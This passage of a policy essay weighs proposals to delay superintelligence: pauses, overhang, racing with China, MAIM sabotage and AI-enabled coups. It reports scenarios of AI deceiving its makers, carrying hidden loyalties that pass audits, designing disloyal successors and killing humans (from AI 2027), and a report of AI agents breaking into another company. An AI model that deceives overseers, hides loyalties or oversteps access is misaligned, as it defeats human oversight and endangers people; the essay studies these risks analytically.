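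Critics have questioned whether the world is that vulnerable. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making such scenarios more likely and warned against relying too heavily on governance. The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million does, which would be thousands of people, far too many if anyone could make such a weapon at home. The objection is stronger for frontier AI because, as long as it requires huge data centres, states might be able to enforce a delay through inspections and limits on chips, without watching everybody.

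### Limited mandates, expiry dates and shared control

One way to make the caretaker safer is to make it less intelligent. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin objects that Goertzel's version is still superintelligent and hard to control. He proposes using narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence. This partly answers Muehlhauser and Salamon, because such a system should be less able to outwit its operators. But it does little about the political problem, and Turchin himself calls the result a global surveillance state. One route suggested in a LessWrong version of the paper is to use narrow AI to improve nuclear planning, achieve world domination, and then set up a police force to prevent research on more advanced AI.

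Another of Turchin's proposals, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, would use a copy of a human mind, on the grounds that it would be more like humans. Its goals might be easier to understand, but a copy of one person's mind would control a worldwide surveillance system.

A narrower mandate would help more with the political problem. A caretaker that could only detect and shut down large AI projects would be much less useful to a tyrant than one that also ran the robots and self-driving cars. Its makers would also have fewer goals to get wrong. But it could not cure diseases or stop a pandemic, so the deaths during the wait would again count against the delay. Bostrom suggests starting with limited measures of this sort in biotechnology, such as tracking key materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, though he expects them to cover only some of the possible dangers.

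An expiry date addresses the worry that a temporary restriction will become permanent. It does nothing to prevent abuse before then, which could last several generations if the restriction runs for 200 years. It also works only if the system keeps the goal its makers gave it, and anyone with a secret override could delete the date.

Shared control is the best answer to the override. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the surveillance system can operate, and each official sees only the information they legitimately need. This would make it harder for one faction to take over. But if a caretaker is more intelligent than the people whose consent it needs, the requirement restrains it only while it complies, so the arrangement depends on solving the technical problem first. Requiring consent can also cause delays, and Bostrom thinks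 a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to act.

That short warning is his reason for considering such a system before anyone clearly needs it. Goertzel's hope that leaders will co-operate once they see the danger is hard to share, since both Cold War superpowers understood the nuclear threat and still managed only limited disarmament. Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might even lower the risk of totalitarianism, if it took the place of a worse one begun in a panic. He admits that it could also raise that risk, because other governments might copy the surveillance without the democratic safeguards.

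## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

Goertzel wanted a superhuman machine to hold back the singularity, and Bostrom thought some dangers might require police who watch everyone. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggested the more ordinary approach of persuading people to build dangerous AI more slowly. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, observed that people worried about extinction had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed getting others to stop as hopelessly ambitious. She wanted them to judge both projects by the same standard.

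### Grace's case that slowing down is possible

Vinge had argued that a law against superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else built them. Grace replied that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Very few scientists anywhere try to modify human embryos, even though governments have no explicit agreement against it, and China imprisoned a man who did.

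Economic incentives also seemed weaker to her than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though some 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses.

These examples show that restraint is possible, though a country that gives up human cloning loses much less than one that gives up advanced AI. Grace therefore also questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race. In one of her games, two players each decide whether to build AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose 10 units, which stands for extinction. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes 10 units from the other. The table shows one player's average result.

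| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other if the chance of extinction is between 45% and 90%. Building is always better below that range, and holding back is always better above it.

Grace made these numbers up, and extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, a player whose rival holds back should build only if the chance of extinction is below about 8%. But a player whose rival is building should still build unless the chance is above 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. Fear of extinction therefore gives the players a much stronger reason to stop together than to stop alone.

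Grace tentatively favored slowing down. She thought even huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, but she considered that worthwhile because safety research would continue, and public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly.

### What the letter asked for

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue.

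The letter called on laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with outside auditing, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also urged policymakers to create new regulators, track large computing facilities, establish legal liability for harm and provide public money for safety research.

The threshold was rather vague. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it, but gave no figure. Anthony Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, put GPT-4's training at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Any fixed limit would have become less strict over time, since better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computation.

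The pause was also too short for its purpose. The institute conceded that the reforms would take longer than six months and hoped the pause would build political will for them. Nobody knew how to prove a powerful AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so after six months the laboratories would have had to either resume without meeting that standard or stay paused indefinitely.

The signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. But no leading laboratory stopped, and no government imposed the moratorium. By February 2024, according to Aguirre, Google had announced a model that was probably more capable than GPT-4, and Meta was assembling over 100 times the computing capacity that GPT-4 had used. Today's frontier models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the proposal is obsolete. OpenAI's two-week halt of one kind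 of training came more than three years after the letter.

Support for the letter was also weaker than its 31,810 signatures suggest. In autumn 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, reported that the organisers found no one to defend a simple six-month pause. He thought people had signed the letter to show support for various stronger or better-timed proposals. One of his objections was that companies would need more than six months to prepare for training their next big models anyway, so the pause might not have stopped anything.

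By September 2025 the Future of Life Institute was asking for much more. Its new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement has 134,015 signatures.

### The overhang argument

Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause could make AI more dangerous by creating an overhang of chips, because a sudden jump in capability leaves less time to notice and correct faults than the same progress in small steps. Bostrom also lists an overhang among the ways a pause can go wrong.

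If the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so a developer that pauses for six months can restart with twice as much. After a one-year pause the increase is fourfold, and after a two-year pause it is sixteenfold. The table shows the computing power used in the largest training run, with the starting level set to 1, assuming that developers use as much as the rules allow.

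| Policy | During month 6 | Just after month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Training pauses, chips accumulate | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Same, but the limit rises gradually afterwards | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Training and chip growth both pause | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If chips accumulate and developers catch up fully, the pause gains nothing in the long run. By month 12 the largest run is as large as it would have been anyway, and researchers have missed the chance to study the systems in between. Lifting the limit gradually avoids a sudden doubling when the pause ends, but computing power must then grow fourfold in six months instead of twofold. If chip growth pauses as well, there is no jump, and everything happens six months later. The limit would have to apply to chip production, though, because chips made and stored during the pause would still allow a jump when it ended.

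A twofold jump in computing power may not be unusual, because a company that trains one flagship model a year using all its computing power already makes fourfold jumps. The jump after a six-month pause is more worrying if developers would otherwise have released many intermediate models, or if the extra power carries a system past a dangerous threshold before anyone has tested for it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of pacing, helps to show when catching up quickly adds risk. The total risk of crossing a stretch of progress is roughly the monthly risk multiplied by the number of months. As an invented example, suppose a stretch takes six months at a 1% monthly risk, for a total of about 6%, but a developer with accumulated chips crosses it in three. If the faster pace doubles the monthly risk, the total is still about 6%, and if it triples the monthly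 risk, the total is about 9%. If the monthly risk depends only on how capable the systems are, the total falls to about 3%, because the developer spends less time at the dangerous levels.

The overhang argument therefore holds only if the monthly danger rises more than proportionally with speed. Belrose had a plausible reason to expect this, since people need time to evaluate a system's behaviour and choose a correction, and faster chips do not make them think faster.

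The size of the jump is also uncertain. Belrose based her own calculation on chips' performance per dollar, which had doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause, but only about 15% faster after six months. Most of the fourfold annual growth in the example would have to come from companies buying more chips, and they might buy fewer if they could not use them for training.

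*Against argument from overhang risk* makes this point about demand, and adds that a pause still gains time in many cases. A commenter replied that chipmakers grew by selling graphics cards for video games, and that customers would keep buying chips to run existing models. That reply is fairly strong, because a company can later use many of the same chips for training.

There is little historical support for the overhang argument. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no clear cases in which a technology leapt forward after an important input had accumulated. A comment on the essay conceded that land speed records were a partial example, though the growth did not last and few people put much effort into breaking them. But as a reader objected, progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on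 computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a laboratory's progress after a pause would fall somewhere between its old rate and a full catch-up, but does not specify where.

### If only the scrupulous stop

The selection effect is the tendency of a pause to hold back only careful developers and so shift the lead towards careless ones. Belrose expected this if only some countries paused, because illegal laboratories would train their models remotely on foreign hardware, the least cautious researchers would join foreign companies, and other governments would spend more to get ahead. She did not think the ban on chemical weapons was an encouraging precedent, because advanced AI would give a far greater military advantage.

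To prevent rivals from catching up during a pause, the letter called for one that included all the key developers, enforced by governments if necessary. The Future of Life Institute added that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system they cannot control. The second argument works only if the rival agrees about the danger, and a reckless developer is dangerous partly because it does not agree.

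The first reply is much weaker in 2026, because the leads are short. Bostrom puts them at a few months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how growing computing power affects agreements to hold back AI, assumes that the follower is six months behind. If a leader stops for six months and its rival advances at the leader's old pace, a three-month lead becomes a three-month deficit, and a six-month lead disappears.

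In the model, a leader with a six-month lead can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This assumes that the follower takes 12 months to close the gap, as it would if it advanced at half the leader's old pace. Neither the lead nor the catch-up time was measured. To rely on the 12-month figure, a leader would need to know how fast its rivals could move, which they have good reason to hide.

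A country that pauses by law can pause somewhat longer than a company without losing its lead, because the law also stops domestic rivals. It still has to consider foreign developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. If the best open-weight models are six months behind the frontier, after a six-month national pause anyone can have a model as good as the country's best. If they are a year behind, the country keeps half its lead, provided open-weight developers do not speed up.

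A company can lose the lead without letting its rival launch superintelligence. In 2023, when superintelligence seemed years away to most developers, a company that fell a few months behind could have caught up. Falling equally far behind matters much more when a launch is near. It also matters who the rival is, because another careful company taking the lead would not raise the chance of a power-dominated launch.

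In one of Grace's models, a developer's rival spends everything on building AI and nothing on safety. The developer should still put all its effort into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. This is because its safety research also helps the rival's system, half as much as it helps its own, and a fairly safe system built by the rival is better than an unsafe one built by the developer.

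This result depends on what the rival is like. Grace assumed that the rival would use the research and had only a 5% chance of spoiling an otherwise good outcome. A group that wanted dominance might ignore the research, and could do far more damage if its system worked. Giving up the race against such a rival could be a serious mistake.

She also thought Americans were wrong to treat China's behaviour as fixed. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, and anyone who can reach Chinese researchers or officials can suggest that China do so.

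### Safety research without new models

Belrose's other main objection was that a pause would stop researchers from learning how to make advanced AI safe. People rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they need to test it, find its faults and try again. A pause would confine researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought already behaved well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and, in her view, produced theories that did little good or misled people.

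The Future of Life Institute wanted researchers to spend the pause making existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. Researchers had barely begun to study GPT-4, so six months of work on it would have been little like the work done before such systems existed. Belrose's objection applies much better to a ten-year pause.

Belrose's critics also doubted that GPT-4's good behaviour showed much. In the exchange Alexander describes, several suggested that an AI might be nice to people who have power over it while secretly having other goals. Belrose thought training would remove a secret murder plot, because training adjusts the whole network and the plot would do nothing to improve the network's score. They did not settle the question. If the critics are right, experiments on more advanced models could be misleading as well as informative, unless researchers can find out what goals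 a model really has.

Some people favoured what Alexander called a "surgical pause", which would start just before AI becomes dangerous and last almost as long as the leader's advantage. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, for example, the West could stop for slightly under two years. Researchers could then study the most informative models. But whoever paused would need to know when AI was about to become dangerous and how far behind the rival was, and a lead of a few months would leave little time for research.

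Pausing late also means that developers spend the pause with more dangerous systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a pause during which nobody learns anything, and whose only benefit is that developers move faster afterwards through the remaining dangerous stages. In the model's example, this benefit equals the added danger if the pause starts 12.8 months into the period of rapid progress, and any later start raises the overall risk. A late pause is therefore worthwhile only if researchers learn enough from it to make up for the added danger.

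### The lives lost to delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made the moral case against slowing down. He defended accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technological development. He argued that AI can save lives by finding cures and preventing car crashes and pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been developed, "a form of murder".

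Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and by raising the lives that AI might end. The letter exempted existing systems and most research. Grace thought narrower systems aimed at medicine might do a lot for longevity, and Aguirre argued that people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without going much beyond the systems of early 2024. Neither claim is certain, and a general-purpose system might find cures that narrower ones would miss. Grace's own example of the strep A vaccine shows that caution can delay a treatment for decades.

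About 31 million people die in six months, which is roughly the most deaths that a six-month delay in superintelligence could cause. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay would save more people now alive than it let die if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This estimate counts every death equally and ignores future generations, and including them would make the case for safety much stronger. However, critics of the letter doubted that six months of research would make AI any safer. If they were right, the pause would not justify even a small loss of life.

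Waiting also prolongs exposure to other dangers. Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was more than a 50% chance of human extinction or severe social decline within a century. Spread evenly, a 50% chance over a century is about 0.7% a year, or a third of a percentage point over a six-month pause. He expected these dangers to take generations to become acute, so the risk during a short pause would be lower than that. He also thought that short, well-designed pauses could help a lot. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* considers his estimate of the danger without AI far too high.

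The medical objection and the overhang argument also weaken each other, so a critic can count part of each harm but not both in full. If developers catch up completely once a pause ends, superintelligence arrives on its original date, and the pause harms only the patients whom the missing intermediate models would have helped. If developers never catch up, cures arrive six months late but there is no dangerous jump.

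## A national project to reach superintelligence first, and the danger of a seizure of power

Grace could recommend giving up a race because she assumed the rival would probably use superintelligence well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, expected the rival to be a dictatorship. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence before China does. According to Lawfare, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

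He wanted the democracies to race until they had a comfortable lead, then slow down and use some of that lead to make superintelligence safe.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

In a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner begins by arguing that billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human, could do decades of weapons research in a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find that country's submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might disable its missiles before it could launch them.

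He did not think the United States was safely ahead. In his view, China could already make good enough chips, and in the previous decade it had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. It lacked the best algorithms, but it could steal them from American laboratories, or wait and steal a finished model. With a stolen AI that could do AI research, it might overtake the United States just by taking fewer precautions.

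Aschenbrenner also explains why it matters so much who wins. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who could join a rebellion or refuse to fire. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with robots that always obey and use near-perfect lie detection to find opponents, so the regime might never end. This makes G very large in the rule S > W + ΔQ × G. Aschenbrenner adds that his fear does not rest on a belief that American values are better. He does not know what the right values are, and he wants a society that can discover and correct its mistakes.

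If China can steal the models, the United States has no lead, however good its researchers are. Aschenbrenner doubted that a private company could keep out the spies of a determined great power, which is one reason he expected the government to take charge. In *The Project*, another chapter of the essay, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories would more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would pay for chips and power, and allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join. He presented this mainly as a prediction but also called it the only sane option.

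Another of Aschenbrenner's objections to private control was that the chief executive of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The executive would not need the employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work by then. Aschenbrenner trusted the state more because laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. He wrote that the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested".

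The lead is supposed to give the project time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thought the project might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A two-year lead would leave enough time for this, but with a two-month lead he expected the project would not stop at all. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. It would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept safety rules and give up its own superintelligence project.

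This is an argument for delay only if the leader is well ahead. If the American lead over China is only a few months, Aschenbrenner's six-month stop would lose the race. Without the stop, his plan would keep the racing and the security but lose the safety work that was meant to justify them. An American crash programme could also shorten the lead by persuading China to start one of its own. Aschenbrenner thought China would make an all-out effort anyway once it understood what was at stake, but a programme the size of the Manhattan Project would help it understand sooner.

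Some critics doubt that a government needs to take over AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that Aschenbrenner pictures superintelligence as a single oracle and army that can do anything on command. If superintelligence is instead an input to thousands of different products, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. That is a good description of how businesses use AI today. The description would fit less well if one model could design weapons, plan a campaign and hack an enemy by itself, since anyone who obtained the model would have all three abilities.

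### How a lead in months becomes a lead in power

Researchers often measure progress in AI by effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and two developers follow the same path *m* months apart. The leader's advantage is then

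*g*^(*m*/12)

| Lead | Tenfold growth a year | Hundredfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 helps put these factors in perspective. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of the next few years, puts the training of GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as many. A developer whose effective compute grows tenfold a year takes 22 months to gain a factor of 67, and one with hundredfold growth takes 11. A six-month lead would be worth that much only if effective compute grew about 4,400-fold a year. The factor of 67 understates the gap between the two models because it leaves out improvements in algorithms.

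Automated research could cause that kind of acceleration. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary research on algorithms that a company completes in one week with AI's help. In their story, an American company called OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 3 in January 2027. They attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power, so OpenBrain's overall progress roughly doubles. A rival without such help falls another month behind every month, so a six-month lead grows to twelve months in half a year.

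A rival can stop the gap from widening by using the same AI. If OpenBrain sells its best model, competitors can use it for their research, and if China steals the model, China's research speeds up too. A company that wants to preserve its advantage therefore has a reason to keep its best model to itself, which also hides the model from the public.

The gap can also close again. In another example from *AI 2027*, AI systems that do research 100 times faster than humans run into diminishing returns and physical limits after 18 to 37 days, because they have used up 5 to 10 years of ordinary progress. Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and its effective compute grows hundredfold in a year and then stops growing. If the follower grows the same way six months later, the leader's advantage is still tenfold at month 12 but gone by month 18.

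The outcome depends on what the leader can do while it is ahead. Hacking an enemy's forces might take days, but building millions of drones requires factories, materials and time. Aschenbrenner considers it only plausible that a lead of mere months would be decisive, and is much more confident about a lead of a couple of years. A short lead would bring dominance only if software alone could disarm a great power or AI could build up an industry extremely fast.

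The same arithmetic applies when a leader stops alone. If it stops for six months while its rival continues, it loses a factor of 3 in relative capability when growth is tenfold a year, and a factor of 10 when growth is hundredfold. Pausing for safety work therefore sacrifices the most power during an intelligence explosion, when researchers may need that work most. If everyone slows down, a lead of the same length gives less advantage. If effective compute grew tenfold in three years instead of one, a six-month lead would amount to a factor of only 1.5, and the leader would find it harder to dominate anyone.

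### Why rivals may not wait

Aschenbrenner expected China to accept an American offer once it saw that it could not win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that China would try to sabotage the project before that point. It would do so because the Americans could dominate China if they controlled their superintelligence, and everyone, including the Chinese, might die if they lost control of it.

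The authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that makes a bid for dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, in steps of increasing severity:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their devices and offices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
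3. The rival openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. It attacks those sites physically, for example with missiles.
5. It attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Some cyberattacks would be hard to detect, because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

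If the threat of sabotage works, it delays superintelligence without requiring any state to trust another. The paper argues that a voluntary halt triggered by dangerous capabilities such as hacking is unlikely to work, because armies want those capabilities. The standoff is not meant to last for decades. The hope is that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, perhaps by an AI that examines the code in a data centre and reports only whether the operator is obeying the rules. The paper recommends that, in the meantime, states make clear which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

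A simple calculation helps to show when a threat of sabotage is believable. A rival gains by attacking if

*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the project will otherwise end in disaster for the rival, *L* is the size of the loss, *q* is the chance that the attack prevents it, and *C* is the cost of attacking, including the risk of retaliation. Suppose that *p* is 20%, *q* is 50% and *L* is 100 units, all invented. An attack is then worth 10 units to the rival. A deniable cyberattack that costs 2 units is worthwhile, but a missile strike that risks a war and costs 30 is not, unless the rival thinks disaster is more than 60% likely.

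Better security could undermine MAIM. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. If the developer didn't believe the threat and carried on, the rival would have to back down or start a war. An advanced AI that is good at finding holes in its own maker's security would make this scenario more likely.

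The rival also has to notice the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold acceleration, which would fit a decade of AI development into one year. At that speed, a rival whose information is two months old has missed what would normally be 20 months of progress. The rival can spot a new data centre by satellite, but not a switch to a better algorithm in an existing one.

Aschenbrenner recognised the temptation to strike first. He wanted the government to guard the data centres, and he hoped the offer to China would prevent a last-minute attack. But to accept the offer, China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that might soon be able to disable China's nuclear weapons. The promise would be easier to believe if the United States made it earlier, while China could still retaliate, but China would then have less reason to accept the terms.

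MAIM makes it harder for a state to launch superintelligence in order to dominate other states. It does much less to stop a president or a general from taking over their own state's project. It could even help them, because a government that expects sabotage will want to conceal its most important project, and secrecy that keeps out foreign spies may also keep out legislators and journalists.

### How the winner could seize power at home

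Aschenbrenner's reason for fearing a dictator with superintelligence applies to democracies too. An elected president with obedient robots would also no longer need generals, who can refuse illegal orders, yet Aschenbrenner relies on those generals to keep the American project in check.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a seizure of power could happen even in an established democracy. Seizing power normally requires many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. The paper identifies three developments that could make those people unnecessary.

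**AI workforces loyal to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems that follow only the leader's orders. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the fight.

The head of an AI project could have a system trained to serve its official owner in every test but to obey the project's head during an attempt to seize power. If AI systems then design their successors, this hidden loyalty could pass to each new generation, including the systems that the armed forces buy.

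**Exclusive access.** A few people inside a company or government might keep the best system for themselves. They could set millions of copies to work on hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design while everyone else relied on older models. The arithmetic of leads also applies within a country. If effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, officials who keep a new model to themselves for six months have a tenfold advantage in effective compute over their own legislature.

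These developments open several routes to power. A president could stay in office after losing an election, because the security forces would no longer contain anyone who might object. A commander could take over automated forces through a badly designed chain of command. A company's chief executive could use hidden loyalties or hacking to gain control of the state's army, or could have AI design new weapons and build a private force. Someone with exclusive access to the AI could also move more slowly, using it to win elections, discredit opponents and weaken the courts until nobody could resist.

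The remedies mostly aim to ensure that several people have to agree before anyone can use the most powerful systems. Davidson and colleagues want developers to make and enforce rules against misuse, so that an AI refuses to help with a coup even if the people in charge order it to. Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, and developers would share their best capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a single corrupted model could not control them all.

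Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so its probability is a matter of judgement. Some of the remedies need techniques that may not exist in time. An auditor who does not know which phrase or event activates a hidden loyalty may have to search an enormous number of possibilities, and if the developer's own AI helps with the search, it may have the same loyalty. Rules and divided control are easier to put in place, but a project that believes it is two months ahead of China will be tempted to postpone them.

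A secret project can still allow some outside scrutiny. Legislators' technical staff can use a model kept in a guarded building, and approve changes to it, without receiving a copy. Aschenbrenner also wanted some oversight, pointing out that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project. He suggested that the Senate confirm the AI project's senior officials. Confirmation would give Congress some control over who ran the project, but not over what they did with the AI once it was working.

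A year of technical safety research also helps less than usual if the wrong people are in charge. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power make it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they have to trust the AI and cannot easily use humans to watch it. Suppose that the chance of losing control is *p*, that everything is lost if this happens, and that the people in charge otherwise destroy a share *m* of the future's value. The expected loss is

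*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*

For the power-seeking group in the opening section's illustration, *p* was 50% and *m* was 74%, which gives an expected loss of 87%. If research lowers *p* to 40%, that loss falls by less than 3 points, to about 84%. For a careful launcher whose *m* is zero, it would fall by the full 10 points. An AI that reliably obeys its owner is safer for the world only if the owner can be trusted, so a delay meant to prevent a power-dominated launch has to produce checks on the owner as well as better control of the AI.

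### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* combines the race with China, the threat of losing control of AI and the concentration of power in one story. At the start, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind, and China has only 12% of the world's AI computing power. China then steals one of OpenBrain's models, and by autumn 2027 it is about two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story branches depending on their decision.

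In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue, largely because China is so close and the committee does not want it to gain control of superintelligence. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to humans. The successor is so useful that politicians and generals come to depend on it. It makes a false peace with China's AI, which is also untrustworthy, and the two countries fill their economies with robots. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons.

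In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to stop relying on Agent-4. Outside researchers join the safety team and find that the system has been deceiving its makers. OpenBrain retires it and builds less capable models that reason in plain English, so that people can follow their thinking. It then works back up to superintelligence. To make up for the lost time, the government gives OpenBrain the use of other American companies' computing power. This time the superintelligence obeys the committee. The United States still holds elections and most people become very rich, but a handful of officials and executives control the most powerful technology in the world.

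The same company launches in both endings, and the delay lasts only a few months. Combining America's computing power in one project makes the delay feasible, but it also removes the domestic rivals who might have limited the committee's power. Rodriguez and Cox therefore describe the story as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

A forecast written as fiction can show that a chain of events is coherent, but it gives little evidence of how likely those events are. AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and advice from more than 100 people, and it describes itself as a prediction, not a recommendation. Its race ending was written first. The second ending, an attempt to find a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting position, still leaves a small committee in charge.

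Whether the slowdown is the better ending depends on how dangerous the race was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 70% chance of losing control, that slowing down cuts this to 20%, and that whoever controls the AI after a race would destroy 30% of the future's value. By the same formula, the expected loss from racing is 79%. The slowdown is better unless the committee would destroy more than about 74% of the value, so even a fairly bad committee is better than the race. But if racing carries only a 20% chance of losing control and slowing down cuts this to 10%, the slowdown is worse if the committee would destroy more than about 38%.

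### When delay makes a seizure of power more likely

The national project has not developed as Aschenbrenner predicted, although his deadline has not passed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts in 2026 and found that those about computing and energy had held up better than those about politics. By May 2026, the American laboratories had not merged, the democracies had not formed a coalition to build superintelligence, and Washington had loosened chip export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security.

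Fortune (2026) reported that AI laboratories wanted the government to play a different role after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They wanted it to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Under this kind of supervision, several companies could still launch a superintelligence, and each would have a reason to report the others. Merging the companies would leave the government fewer projects to inspect, but nobody outside the merged project could match it if a faction took it over.

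The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also now favours a longer delay. It wants the major powers to agree on a verified slowdown that would spread the arrival of superintelligence over many years, perhaps ten, instead of one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group argues that slower development would reduce both the concentration of power in particular countries and companies and the risk of losing control. The arithmetic of leads supports this argument, provided that everyone slows down by a similar amount.

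For the United States, a power-dominated launch could come about in two ways. An authoritarian rival might launch first, with probability *a*. If it did not, someone seeking dominance might take control of the American launch, with probability *b*. The total chance is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Scenario | Rival launches first (*a*) | American launch captured (*b*) | Total |
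|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies race | 15% | 5% | 19% |
| One secret national project races | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| The project delays and adds strong checks, and its lead holds | 8% | 8% | 15% |
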